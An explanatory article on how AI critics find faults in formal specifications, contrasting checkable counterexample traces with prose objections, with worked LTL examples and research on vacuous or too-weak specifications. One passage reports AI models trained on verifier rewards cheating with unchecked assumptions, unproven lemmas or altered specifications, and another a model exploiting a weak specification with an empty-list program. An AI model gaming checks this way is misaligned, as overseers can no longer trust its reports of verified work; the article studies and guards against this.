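# Checkable counterexamples and prose objections in AI critiques of specifications

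## What is an AI critique of a specification, and what forms does it take?

A formal specification is a mathematically precise statement of how a system may behave. Engineers use one to test a program, prove it correct or tell an AI system what to build. A specification can be faulty, and an AI system that looks for such faults is a critic. The critic can give a concrete example of behaviour that the specification wrongly allows or wrongly rules out, or it can describe a flaw in words.

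Participants in a September 2025 research seminar could not agree on what the word "specification" covers, according to the seminar's report, *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues. Some meant a contract for a program, while others would have counted almost any software artefact, including code. A machine can check an objection only if the specification is formal. A program can then often decide whether a given behaviour conforms to it.

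For a single function, a behaviour is an input together with its output. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list. The example specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. A correct function satisfies this specification, but for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 the wrong answer 100 does too.

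A system that runs over time, such as a server or an AI agent, requires a longer record called a trace, which lists the steps of one possible run in order. The specification permits some traces and forbids the rest.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification matches what people meant. NASA's *SWE-055*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, illustrates the difference with the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. A ground program supplied data in English units, as its requirements stated, but the interface documentation called for metric units. Verifying the program against its requirements would have found no error, but validating the requirements against the interface documentation could have prevented the loss.

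A verifier is a program that checks whether code satisfies a specification in every case the specification covers, including those nobody thought to test. Verifiers used to be laborious to use because experts had to write the proofs, or hints for them, by hand. AI agents now do much of that work. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote security software together with its proofs, and the verifier established 49,280 separate proof obligations. Philipp puts the cost of supervising the agents at a twentieth to a fortieth of the cost of comparable work by hand, though that figure rests on a single comparison.

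Some of the software was still wrong. In the program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. Every proof succeeded and the opening handshake appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The proofs covered run-time errors such as overflows, but nobody had specified the order of the fields. Philipp concludes that the job left to humans is to review the specification against the standard.

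Philipp had the SSH documents as a standard. They fix the order of the fields, and a program that gets the order wrong will fail a test against OpenSSH. Much software has no such reference. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls validating specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is correct. A critic cannot make that decision for the user, but it can show them where to look.

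### A trace and a sentence

Suppose an AI agent manages the files on someone's computer, and its specification has one rule: no deletion before an approval. Read literally, the rule requires an approval somewhere before every deletion in a trace. One critic responds with the trace "approve, delete, delete". Another writes only "the rule does not handle repeated deletions properly".

A reader can test the trace in a few seconds. The approval precedes both deletions, so the rule permits the whole run. The reader doesn't need to understand the critic's reasoning or trust its honesty, and a program can do the same check. If the critic had offered "delete, approve" as a permitted run, the reader could have caught the mistake just as quickly. Whoever rewords the rule later can test the new wording against the same trace.

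The sentence names a topic but doesn't specify the problem. It may mean that one approval permits any number of deletions, or that the agent can try to delete the same file twice and nobody has decided what the second attempt should do. It may even mean the opposite, that the rule is too strict for somebody who wants to clear out a folder. An author could reply that the rule already handles repeated deletions, since each one must follow an approval, and nothing in the objection would show who is right. The objection might still point to a real flaw, but the reader would have to work out the counterexample "approve, delete, delete" without the critic's help.

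Both forms have precedents in AI research. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, and by a critique they meant a critical comment in natural language. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), AI auditors must try to refute specifications of software fixes with a concrete counterexample. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies critiques of answers to mathematical questions and defines a critique as a claim plus a witness, meaning something that lets another party evaluate the claim. A witness can be a failing test, but it doesn't have to be executable, so a pair of incompatible interpretations of the same question also qualifies.

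The file rule needs a pair of interpretations because its wording, "no deletion before an approval", could mean two things. The trace shows that one approval can cover two deletions, and whether that is a fault depends on what the rule's writers intended. If they wanted one approval per deletion, the trace shows a real hole, because the user agreed to lose only an old draft and the agent deleted the holiday photographs as well. If they wanted one approval per session, the agent worked exactly as planned, because the user approved the clean-up once and expected the agent to get on with it.

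Lahiri gives a smaller example of the same problem. Someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program might return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs twice. Each output is correct under one reading of the request. If a critic included both readings with its example, the person who made the request could say in a word which one they meant.

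### The permission claim and the intent claim

A counterexample therefore involves two claims. The permission claim is that the specification allows the behaviour shown (or forbids it, if the complaint is that the specification rules out something useful). The intent claim is that the specification's authors would want the opposite verdict. The objection succeeds only if both claims are true.

If the permission claim is false, the critic has misread the specification, and its authors can drop the matter. If the intent claim is false, the specification was right about this behaviour, and changing it to satisfy the critic makes it worse. For example, under the session reading, changing the file rule would force a user who wants to delete two hundred files to approve each deletion separately.

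Checking the permission claim can require very little trust. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces "certificates of weakness" for specifications in Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier. Each certificate contains a second program that satisfies the same specification as the original, and an input on which the two programs give different answers. One example program computes how many rungs a ladder needs so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced this program with one that always answers 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original answers 462. Both programs pass verification, so the specification permits both answers, and anyone can rerun the check in Dafny without trusting whoever made the certificate.

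Few people would defend 0 as an answer to that question, but the certificate does not contain that judgement. In *DafnyCert*, Silva and colleagues call a specification weak when it permits more than one output for some input, and sometimes more than one output is fine. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification fixes the length of the result but does not require the result to come from the collection. For a collection that holds [1, 2] and [3], it permits the answer [9], which is plainly a defect. With the missing requirement added, the specification still counts as weak, because for a collection that holds [1] and [3] it permits either list. Either answer would satisfy a user who asked for any shortest list.

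Writing the intent down formally and comparing it with the specification does not settle a claim about intent, because the new text needs validation as much as the specification did. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, wrote two formal versions of the conditions on correct outputs for 3,037 programming problems and proved that the versions agree. Experts who reviewed 300 of those problems still found nine errors in which both versions encoded the same misunderstanding.

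Researchers who cannot ask the authors what they intended usually use a recorded stand-in, such as a set of tests or a program known to be correct. Ma and colleagues use the original description of each software fault, human-written tests and the accepted repair. They acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an informally stated intention. A stand-in makes it possible to judge whether the critic is right, but that judgment is reliable only to the extent that the stand-in matches what people wanted.

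### Too weak and too strong

A perfect specification permits exactly the behaviours that its authors intend. A specification is too weak if it permits a behaviour they don't intend, and too strong if it rules out a behaviour they do intend.

Assume that the authors of the file rule wanted one approval per deletion, and that they never meant the rule to cover temporary files that the agent makes for itself. Then each region has an occupant:

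| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | approve, delete | approve, delete, delete (the rule is too weak) |
| Forbidden | create temporary file, delete temporary file (the rule is too strong) | delete |

So one short rule can have both faults, and they need opposite repairs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) contains a similar case, an AI-written specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The specification passes verification, but it guarantees only that a lower-case letter becomes some capital letter, not necessarily the matching one, and it excludes legitimate inputs such as "+". Fixing it requires a stronger guarantee about the output and a looser restriction on inputs.

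A limit on inputs can make a specification look both too strong and too weak. If a specification excludes "+", it looks too strong because callers may not pass that character. But the exclusion also lets the function return anything if it does receive "+". Huang and colleagues count every output as permitted for an excluded input, so by their measure the same clause makes the specification too weak. Which label fits depends on whether the specification is meant to constrain the caller or the function.

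Many papers use "soundness" and "completeness" to describe specifications that are not too weak and not too strong, but which term means which varies. In *VERINA* (2025), a collection of programming tasks for testing AI systems, a sound specification accepts only correct programs, so "sound" means not too weak and "complete" means not too strong. Lahiri reverses the terms, so that a sound specification does not reject valid programs and a complete one rejects incorrect ones. Ma and colleagues use the terms as Lahiri does. Huang and colleagues do too, except that they judge a specification against what the program actually does, without considering intent.

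A reader who sees "sound but incomplete" therefore has to check the paper's definitions to know whether the specification allows bad behaviour or excludes good behaviour. For example, the specification for the largest number in a list, which permits the answer 100, is incomplete by Huang and colleagues' definition and unsound by *VERINA*'s. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same terms but also reports the share of valid outputs that a specification accepts and the share of invalid outputs that it rejects.

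## What does a machine confirm when it accepts a counterexample?

Let P be the set of behaviours that a specification permits and I the set that people intend. A critic who calls the specification too weak claims that some behaviour t is in P but not in I, and one who calls it too strong claims that some t is in I but not in P. Each criticism combines a permission claim, about whether t is in P, with an intent claim, about whether t is in I.

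The specification's text determines P, so a program given the text and t can often compute whether t is in P. The text doesn't determine I, however. The file rule has the same wording whether its authors want one approval per deletion or one per session, but "approve, delete, delete" is in I only in the second case. A program given only the rule and the trace must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A faster computer or a better program wouldn't help, because the input doesn't include which of the two its authors want.

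*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) treats the specification of a single function and the intention behind it as two relations between inputs and outputs, and calls the specification faithful when the relations are equal. Since nobody has the intended relation in full, the paper instead uses a finite set of inputs and outputs whose status is already known.

### Checking a trace by hand

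For rules about the order of events, the usual formal language is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". An LTL formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. The file rule becomes:

(not delete) W approve

W is the operator "weak until". "A W B" is true if A holds at every step until B does. The word "weak" covers the case where B never comes, and then A must hold to the end. So the agent may not delete anything until the first approval, and if no approval ever comes it may not delete anything at all. (Plain "until" would also demand that an approval eventually arrive, and would reject a quiet session in which nobody approves or deletes anything.)

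A checker can work from the last step of the trace back to the first. At any step, "A W B" is true if B is true there. It is also true if A is true there and "A W B" is true at the next step, or there is no next step. On "approve, delete, delete" this gives:

- Step 3 (delete): there is no approval, and "not delete" is false, so the formula is false.
- Step 2 (delete): false for the same reason.
- Step 1 (approve): there is an approval, so the formula is true.

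The trace is in P because only the value at step 1 counts. The rule enforces nothing after the first approval, and this is the gap, if the rule's writers regard it as one.

Suppose they do, because they wanted one approval for each deletion. They might try this repair:

G(delete → Y((not delete) S approve))

G means "always", so the formula after it must be true at every step. The arrow means "if … then". Y means "yesterday" and is true when the formula after it was true one step earlier. It is false at the first step because no step comes before it. S means "since". "A S B" is true if B holds now or held at some earlier step, and A has held at every step after that. Together, these mean the repair requires an approval before each deletion by the agent, with no other deletion in between.

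| | Step 1: approve | Step 2: delete | Step 3: delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| (not delete) S approve | true | false | false |
| Y((not delete) S approve) | false | true | false |
| delete → Y((not delete) S approve) | true | true | false |

G requires the last row to be true at every step, but it is false at step 3 because the first deletion used up the approval. The repaired rule therefore rejects the trace.

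The same calculation can also count against the repaired rule. Say a user ticks two files and the agent then deletes both, which gives the trace "approve, approve, delete, delete". The last row is false at the final deletion, since another deletion now stands between it and the approvals. So the repaired rule forbids approving two files in advance. A critic could offer this trace as evidence that the repair is too strong, and a machine would confirm that the rule forbids it. Whether the authors mind is another question about I, which the old wording didn't raise.

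### One run is cheap to check, all runs are not

The repaired formula has seven parts: "approve", "delete", "not delete" and four larger ones. Three steps therefore require 21 truth values, and the checker computes each one from values it already has for the same step or a neighbouring one. A log of a million steps would require seven million values, which is little work for a computer. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012) states that the usual method's running time is at most quadratic in the combined size of the formula and trace. It also proves that many processors can share the work efficiently, even when the formula includes operators that refer to the past, such as "yesterday" and "since".

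Checking every run that a system could produce is a different problem, called model checking. For LTL it is PSPACE-complete, with or without past operators, a result that Markey (2004), in *Past is for Free*, credits to Sistla and Clarke. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. According to *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008), Sistla and Clarke's 1985 paper found that restricting the temporal operators leaves the problem either PSPACE-complete or NP-complete, depending on which are allowed. NP-complete problems have no known fast general method either.

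Markey's adaptation of one of their proofs shows where the difficulty comes from. For example, a system might pass through forty forks in a row, where going left or right at each fork sets one variable to true or false. The system needs only about eighty states, but it has roughly a trillion runs, one for each way of setting the forty variables. A formula whose only temporal operator is "eventually" can express a list of constraints on the variables. Deciding whether any run meets them all is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Someone who already has a run that meets the constraints can prove it by replaying the run.

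So a critic may spend a week of computing time searching for a bad trace that a reader can then check in a moment.

### Behaviours that never end

Some complaints are that a required event never happens. For example, a specification may require that every approved deletion eventually takes place, written G(approve → F delete), where F means "eventually". An approval followed by ten thousand idle steps doesn't break this rule, because the deletion might come at the next step. Only an infinite trace can break it, and nobody can write out every step of an infinite trace.

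The remedy is a loop, which consists of a finite opening followed by a finite segment that repeats forever. Here the opening is "approve" and the segment is "idle". Markey notes that if the formula looks only at the future, the time to check a loop grows with the size of the loop multiplied by the size of the formula.

Past operators make loops a little harder to check, because the first step of the repeating segment has two predecessors, one in the opening and one at the end of the segment. Suppose the counterexample is "approve" followed by "delete" forever, and the formula is the repaired file rule. The first deletion is legal because it comes straight after the approval, but the second comes after another deletion and is illegal. Both deletions are the same step of the loop, so a checker that examined the segment only once would get the wrong answer. Markey proves that such changes between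 passes stop after a number of passes that depends on how deeply the formula nests its past operators. The checker writes out enough passes to get beyond that point and then proceeds as usual, still in polynomial time.

If a system with finitely many states has any run that breaks an LTL formula, then it has a looping run that breaks it, by a theorem that Markey also takes from Sistla and Clarke. A program with unbounded numbers can instead run forever without ever returning to the same state. *SV-LIB 1.0* (Beyer, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) defines a common file format for verification tools in which a counterexample that runs forever consists of a finite opening and a condition that stays true from then on. One of its examples is a loop that adds 1 to x while y is above 0, and lowers y only until it reaches 1. The printed counterexample gives the lasting condition as y = 0. This looks like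 a slip, because the loop would stop at 0, and the value that lasts is 1. A reader can find this out by stepping through a few lines of code, which isn't possible for most mistakes in prose.

Whether an endless loop counts against a rule can also depend on what the rule assumes. yamafaktory's *Formal* is a tool built on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its documentation gives the example of a counter that one action raises and another resets. The property to check is that a count above zero always returns to zero later. The tool refutes this property with a loop that keeps raising the counter forever. With the added assumption that somebody presses reset again and again, the tool accepts a proof of the same property. Similarly, if the idle agent's specification assumes that the agent never ignores a pending task forever, it no longer permits "approve" followed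 by endless idling.

### Pairs and programs as evidence

For a single function, the simplest evidence against a specification is an input with its output. Agarwal and colleagues use a function that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero. One faulty specification requires only that the returned position hold the right number. Given the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, it accepts position 3, though the first 20 is at position 1. Another doesn't allow the answer −1, which means "not found", so it rejects the correct output when the function searches the same list for 24. An input alone can also be evidence, as when a specification that doesn't require a sorted list accepts 3, 2, 3.

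For some pairs, the intent claim is already settled. One program in Philipp's collection of verified security software implements FrodoKEM, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys. Its encoding routine packed two bits into each number, which is right for the scheme's smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof of freedom from run-time errors succeeded, and so did the tests for the smallest set. The fault showed up when Philipp ran tests with known correct answers for the larger sets. Because the right answers were on record, there was nothing to argue about, but finding the fault depended just as much on testing the larger sets.

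The verifier can also check a pair before anyone runs any code. An earlier paper by Lahiri, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), proposes this kind of symbolic test as an automatic measure of specification quality. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) builds such tests into Dafny programs and finds them effective at exposing postconditions (the part of a specification that constrains the output) that are too weak. When Dafny verifies a test that calls a function, it relies on the function's specification and ignores the code inside. If the test expects the answer 1 and the specification also allows 3, the proof fails. A failed proof only hints that the specification is too weak, because the verifier may have needed help proving a true statement, or the specification may allow several acceptable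 answers.

The remaining form of evidence is a wrong program that passes the verifier. Suppose a sorting function has the postcondition "the output is sorted". A program that always returns the empty list will verify, since an empty list is sorted, even though nobody would accept it as a sorting program.

This also happens outside textbooks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which AI models must write code and prove it correct, includes a specification meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. It requires that the output be in order, and that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. If the program leaves a number out, "is in the output" and "occurs once in the output" are both false, so the condition holds. A model found that the proof checker accepts a program that returns the empty list. By the same reasoning,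 any sorted selection of distinct numbers from the input would also be accepted.

A verified program covers more than a single input-output pair, because verification shows that the specification permits the program's output on every valid input. A reader can run the program on any valid input to get a pair. But if the specification's conditions on inputs contradict each other, no input is valid, so every program verifies and there is no pair to extract. It therefore helps to attach a specific input, as the certificates of weakness in *DafnyCert* do. As with those certificates, the critic still has to judge that the program is wrong.

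### When the machine returns no verdict

An LTL formula always gets a verdict on a finite trace, because "always" and "eventually" range over the trace's finitely many steps. Specifications of functions can be harder to check, because they often apply "for every" or "there is" to all whole numbers, and a program can't try them all.

Suppose a specification accepts an input n if there is a whole number m with m × m = n. For n = 9, a program that counts upwards finds 3 and stops. For n = 10, it counts forever, although a person can see that no m above 10 could work. An unbounded search like this can confirm that a number exists but can never rule it out. If the specification limits m to the range from 0 to n, eleven trials show that no such m exists for n = 10. Agarwal and colleagues run specifications as programs when the verifier can't decide a case. For these runs, they support only quantifiers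 with explicit bounds, and they record a case as indeterminate if the run crashes or exceeds its time limit.

When a test reaches no verdict, its result can be misread as a verdict on the specification. Nair and colleagues describe an AI-written specification for the same task of sorting and removing duplicates. One of their tests offers the input 5, 2, 2, 5 with the wrong output 2, 2, 5. The specification excludes that output because it has a clause against duplicates. But the test could not obtain a procedure for deciding whether the specification was true, and the specification scored 0 both for accepting valid outputs and for rejecting invalid ones. As Nair and colleagues point out, those zeros are not evidence that it accepted this bad output or rejected any good one, although they could be misread as showing that it was wrong about everything. The format of Beyer and colleagues makes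 this mistake harder to make by giving verifiers separate answers for "incorrect", "unknown", "unsupported" and "error".

A correct program that fails to verify is poor evidence that a specification is too strong. The specification may forbid what the program does, or the verifier may have failed to find a proof. A single correct input-output pair that the specification demonstrably rejects is better evidence.

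### What a confirmation rests on

Even when the machine returns the verdict "permitted", someone still has to trust the checker. For a trace, the checker is a small program that fills in a table like the one above, and a doubtful reader could write another in an afternoon. Verifiers are far larger, and they deliberately include ways to bypass their checks. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) sorts these into three families: statements that tell the verifier to assume something, lemmas declared without a proof, and instructions to skip part of the program. They are useful while a proof is unfinished, but they would make a counterexample worthless, because a wrong program with the right unchecked assumption verifies against any specification, even a perfect one.

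In the paper, AI models are trained with rewards for verified code, so an audit checks each submission for such constructs and for any change to the specification. Audit failures fell to near zero on two of the tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on another once cheating no longer earned a reward. The audit works from a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss constructs that aren't on the list. yamafaktory's tool takes similar precautions. It rejects proofs that can run code, since such code could print a fake verdict, and it rechecks every accepted proof in a second copy of Lean that runs none of the proof's code.

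The verdict also depends on what the symbols mean. The repaired file rule used a "yesterday" that is false at the first step. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner also define a weak version that is true there. With the weak version, the repaired rule permits a trace that begins with an unapproved deletion, which the original rule forbade. Two people could therefore write down the same formula, check the same trace and get opposite verdicts without either making an error. The end of a trace is also ambiguous. If "approve" is the complete record of a session, "eventually delete" is false, but if the session is still going, a later deletion could still make it true. A critic therefore has to state which definitions its verdict uses.

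Turning the critic's story into a trace also loses detail. The story of the lost holiday photographs becomes "approve, delete, delete", without the file names. An agent that tries to delete a single draft, finds that the deletion failed and tries again produces the same trace. The checker therefore gives both stories the same verdict, though few people would object to the second. To treat the two differently, both the trace and the rule have to specify which file each event concerns.

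Agarwal and colleagues guard against such losses when an AI agent converts test cases from plain text into typed data. The agent must also write a program that converts the data back, and they keep a test only if the result matches the original text byte for byte. This check catches dropped fields and merged cases. It would be less useful for a story in ordinary English, which has no single correct wording to compare against, so a person has to read the story beside the trace.

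### Spurious counterexamples

A checker that confirms that t is in P uses only the specification and the trace, so its result doesn't establish that the real system could ever produce t.

Engineers who check hardware and software know a version of this problem, because they often check a simplified model instead of the full system. Here, a counterexample is a run in which the system breaks its specification. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with a traffic light. The real light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the specification requires that it always return to red. To save work, someone merges green and yellow into a single state called "go". The step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", which the merged model allows the light to repeat forever. A model checker therefore reports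 the endless trace "red, go, go, go …". The real light cannot produce this trace, so Clarke and colleagues call the counterexample spurious.

Their remedy is a cycle that starts with a program checking the simplified model. If the model satisfies the specification, so does the full system, because the model has every behaviour of the system and some extra ones. If the check produces a counterexample, the program tests whether the full system can reproduce it. If it can, the program reports the counterexample to the user. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program finds the point where the full system can no longer follow the trace, splits the merged state there and starts again. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, the program found a subtle error after three rounds of splitting.

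A behaviour that can't happen may still be good evidence, depending on what it is evidence against. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two numbers by moving units from y to x while y is above 0. Its loop is annotated with the condition that x + y never changes, which is true but too weak to prove that the program returns the right sum. The counterexample shows this by starting with x = 1 and y = 1, then jumping to x = 3 and y = −1. The total is still 2, as the condition requires, but the loop now stops and the program returns 3. No real run ever reaches y = −1, so the counterexample would be worthless as a bug report, but it correctly shows that the annotation should have ruled out a negative y.

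Critiques of specifications can go wrong at the same point. Suppose the file agent runs in a program that locks the delete command after each use until the user approves again. "Approve, delete, delete" can't happen there, but the permission claim is still true, because the rule permits the trace even if nothing produces it. A critic who says that the agent will delete the photographs is wrong, while one who says that the rule wouldn't stop an agent from deleting them is right. The missing restriction will matter if somebody removes the lock or installs the agent elsewhere.

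To support the stronger claim, the critic needs a run of the actual system or a model of it that people have reason to trust. According to yamafaktory's documentation, a proof concerns a Lean model of the code, and nothing certifies that the model is faithful. The tool can compare the model with the code on a list of chosen inputs, five in the documentation's example, but the reader has to trust that they match on every other input.

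## Which defects can a counterexample show, and which need prose?

A single trace can show that a specification is too weak or too strong. But no example can prove a critic's claim that two rules contradict each other, because that claim means no behaviour satisfies both. A trace also can't show that the file rule ignores which file the user approved, because the traces leave that information out.

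| Defect | Evidence | Example with the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | A permitted trace that nobody wanted | approve, delete, delete |
| Too strong | A forbidden trace that somebody wanted | create temporary file, delete temporary file |
| Contradictory | A proof that no behaviour satisfies all the rules | "Empty the folder at midnight" and "no deletion before an approval", on a night without an approval |
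| Vacuous (satisfied for an irrelevant reason) | A check that part of the specification can change without effect | An approval rule for an agent that never deletes anything |
| Breaks a rule about several runs, such as secrecy | A set of traces, each harmless alone | Two runs that differ only in a private folder but show the public different things |
| Missing concept | Prose, until somebody enlarges the vocabulary | approve file A, delete file B |
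| Unmodelled part | Prose, or a record of the real system | Overwriting a file instead of deleting it |
| False assumption about the environment | Prose, or a record of the assumption failing | A script that clicks "approve" by itself |

### One example in each direction

The case-swapping function in *Spec-Harness* needs two examples because its specification has two defects. The specification permits the answer "Q" for "b", which shows that the postcondition is too weak, and it excludes the input "+", which shows that the precondition (the part that limits the inputs) is too strong.

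A single quality score does not show this. An earlier measure scores a specification by the fraction of slightly altered programs that fail verification against it. The faulty specification scores 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and one with an exact postcondition 0.94. Removing the bad precondition fixes one of the two faults but raises the score only to 0.39, and that gain comes from a proof that failed for an unrelated reason.

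*Spec-Harness* scores the precondition and the postcondition separately, and in each direction. To test a postcondition, it replaces the program with a stub that fixes one input and one output. The verifier tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair, and also that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the pair doesn't count. The right outputs come from running a reference program, which stands in for intent, and the wrong ones come from making small changes to the right outputs, such as adding 1.

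The test covered 14,934 specifications of Java functions, written by six language models and two older tools, that had all passed a verifier. Only 35.6% had a postcondition that passed at least three quarters of the checks with right outputs and at least three quarters of those with wrong ones, and 22.7% had no postcondition at all. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest models. Two human raters judged 100 of the specifications, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on 67.

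Knowing the direction of a fault helps even without an example. In another trial, coding agents could request the four scores while they worked, but not the test cases behind them. With the scores, OpenAI's Codex wrote adequate postconditions for 75% of the tasks in one collection, up from 60%, and for 41% in another, up from 25%. Anthropic's Claude Code improved less, from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%. Its specifications passed verification less often, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

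A model can write a rule that is too strong when it reads a local remark as a general one. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) gave three Claude models the prose descriptions of five access policies and had them write rules for what the system must always refuse. In one description, only members of the sales department can send, view or search invoices. But another rule in the same policy lets auditors read invoices, so refusing everyone outside sales would block the auditors.

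Of the 109 rules that transcribed an explicit restriction, 63 would have refused requests that the policy grants. One of the authors did no better, with 16 of 23 rules failing in this way. Every failure came with a concrete request as its counterexample, and the policy's formal rules stood in for intent. The check covered every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. Sampling would have been much less reliable. If a rule wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 misses all of them about half the time.

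### Contradictions need a proof

Rules can contradict each other only in some situations. "Empty the folder at midnight" and "no deletion before an approval" are compatible on any night when the user has approved something. If midnight comes without an approval, every possible response breaks one of the rules. The evidence for such a contradiction consists of a situation and a proof that no response to it is acceptable.

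*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents a tool that searches for such situations in requests to AI systems. In one request, for an online shop's checkout, shipping is free from $50, and adding items must never lower the amount charged. A basket of $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while a basket of $50.00 costs $50.00. Both prices follow the shipping rule, but together they break the second rule. The tool found this pair within about a minute, before anyone had written any code, and a reader can confirm it by subtraction.

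Three Claude models each wrote a program for this request. All three mentioned the conflict, and each resolved it in its own way and wrote between 134 and 745 tests, which its program passed. Each program still broke one of the rules. Across ten such tasks, the models' summaries named the planted conflict in 25 of 30 cases, so prose often catches contradictions too. But no model identified the conflict in a loyalty scheme whose rules made a customer's tier depend on their points but never let it go down. The tool found that conflict in two seconds and showed it with a sequence of four calls.

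A proof of contradiction applies to the rules as somebody formalised them. In another of Shashank's tests, a prompt required an email with a greeting, three sentences about features, a sentence on the benefit of each feature, and a body of under seven sentences. The tool proved that no email could comply, since the required sentences add up to seven if the greeting counts as part of the body. An AI judge didn't count the greeting, so it passed all three emails it saw. That reading is reasonable, and only the person who wrote the prompt can say whether it is right.

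### Rules that do no work

An agent with no delete command satisfies the repaired file rule, G(delete → Y((not delete) S approve)), because "delete" is never true. It would still satisfy the rule if everything after the arrow were replaced with "false", so we can't learn anything about approvals from a proof that this agent obeys the rule.

This suggests a general test. *LASA* (2025), on AI-written properties of computer chips, uses a standard definition in which a system satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. To test a part, one replaces it with "true", then with "false", and checks the system both times. If the verdicts agree, the part made no difference, and the evidence is the pair of verdicts instead of a trace.

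Vacuity was common in early hardware verification. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes IBM engineers who found that about 20% of formulas were trivially true when they first verified a design. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity.

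In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues check the specification of a single function for two extreme cases. They have the verifier try to prove that no input meets the precondition, and that every possible output meets the postcondition. Either proof establishes a defect without a reference program or a known correct answer, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the specification is useful.

Systems that try to pass a verifier can end up with impossible preconditions. Houdini, one of the older tools in the *Spec-Harness* comparison, starts with many possible clauses and deletes those that the verifier disproves. But a verifier assumes preconditions and never disproves them, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest pass rate in the comparison, 94% on one collection of tasks, but in 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid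 input. One valid input is enough to show the fault, provided that somebody knows it is valid.

Mathematical statements can be empty in the same way. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the original proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. The authors added the check after such a case, in which a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals was empty even though its translation back into English had passed as faithful.

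A vacuous rule isn't always a mistake. Of the 113 rules that the AI models wrote for Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 12 applied to no request. Some concerned "registered private receivers", in a system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered. These rules followed the policy's text and would apply as soon as a private receiver registered. The check shows that a rule currently has no effect, and the policy's owner has to decide whether that is a mistake.

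### Proofs with little to prove

The postcondition can also be missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a system that writes and verifies programs in Dafny, then converts them to Python. They rebuilt the system from an earlier paper and ran it on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts at each of 164 programming problems.

Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Only 5.3% of those had a postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification. On two other collections of problems, the last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%. The likely cause is the prompt, which the rebuilt system copied from the original. The prompt's example program has no postcondition, only a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests when the program runs. Most of the programs were still correct, since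 92.6% of the attempts passed the problems' original tests, but the proofs did very little to establish this.

The 1.9% figure doesn't measure how many specifications are good, because the check tests only for a reference to the separate specification. It rejects a good postcondition such as "the result is twice x" if the program states it directly, and it accepts a reference to a useless definition. In one illustration, a definition called MaxCorrect is supposed to describe the largest number in a list but requires only that the answer not be negative. A reference to MaxCorrect passes the check, even though the specification permits the answer 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. That list and answer demonstrate the fault, which scanning the text for references cannot do.

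Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, VCG, which rejects programs without such a reference. Emergence AI's description of the system, *VCG*, reports that about 27% of verified components lacked one before the check was added. Even with the check, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. Faulty specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in translating the programs.

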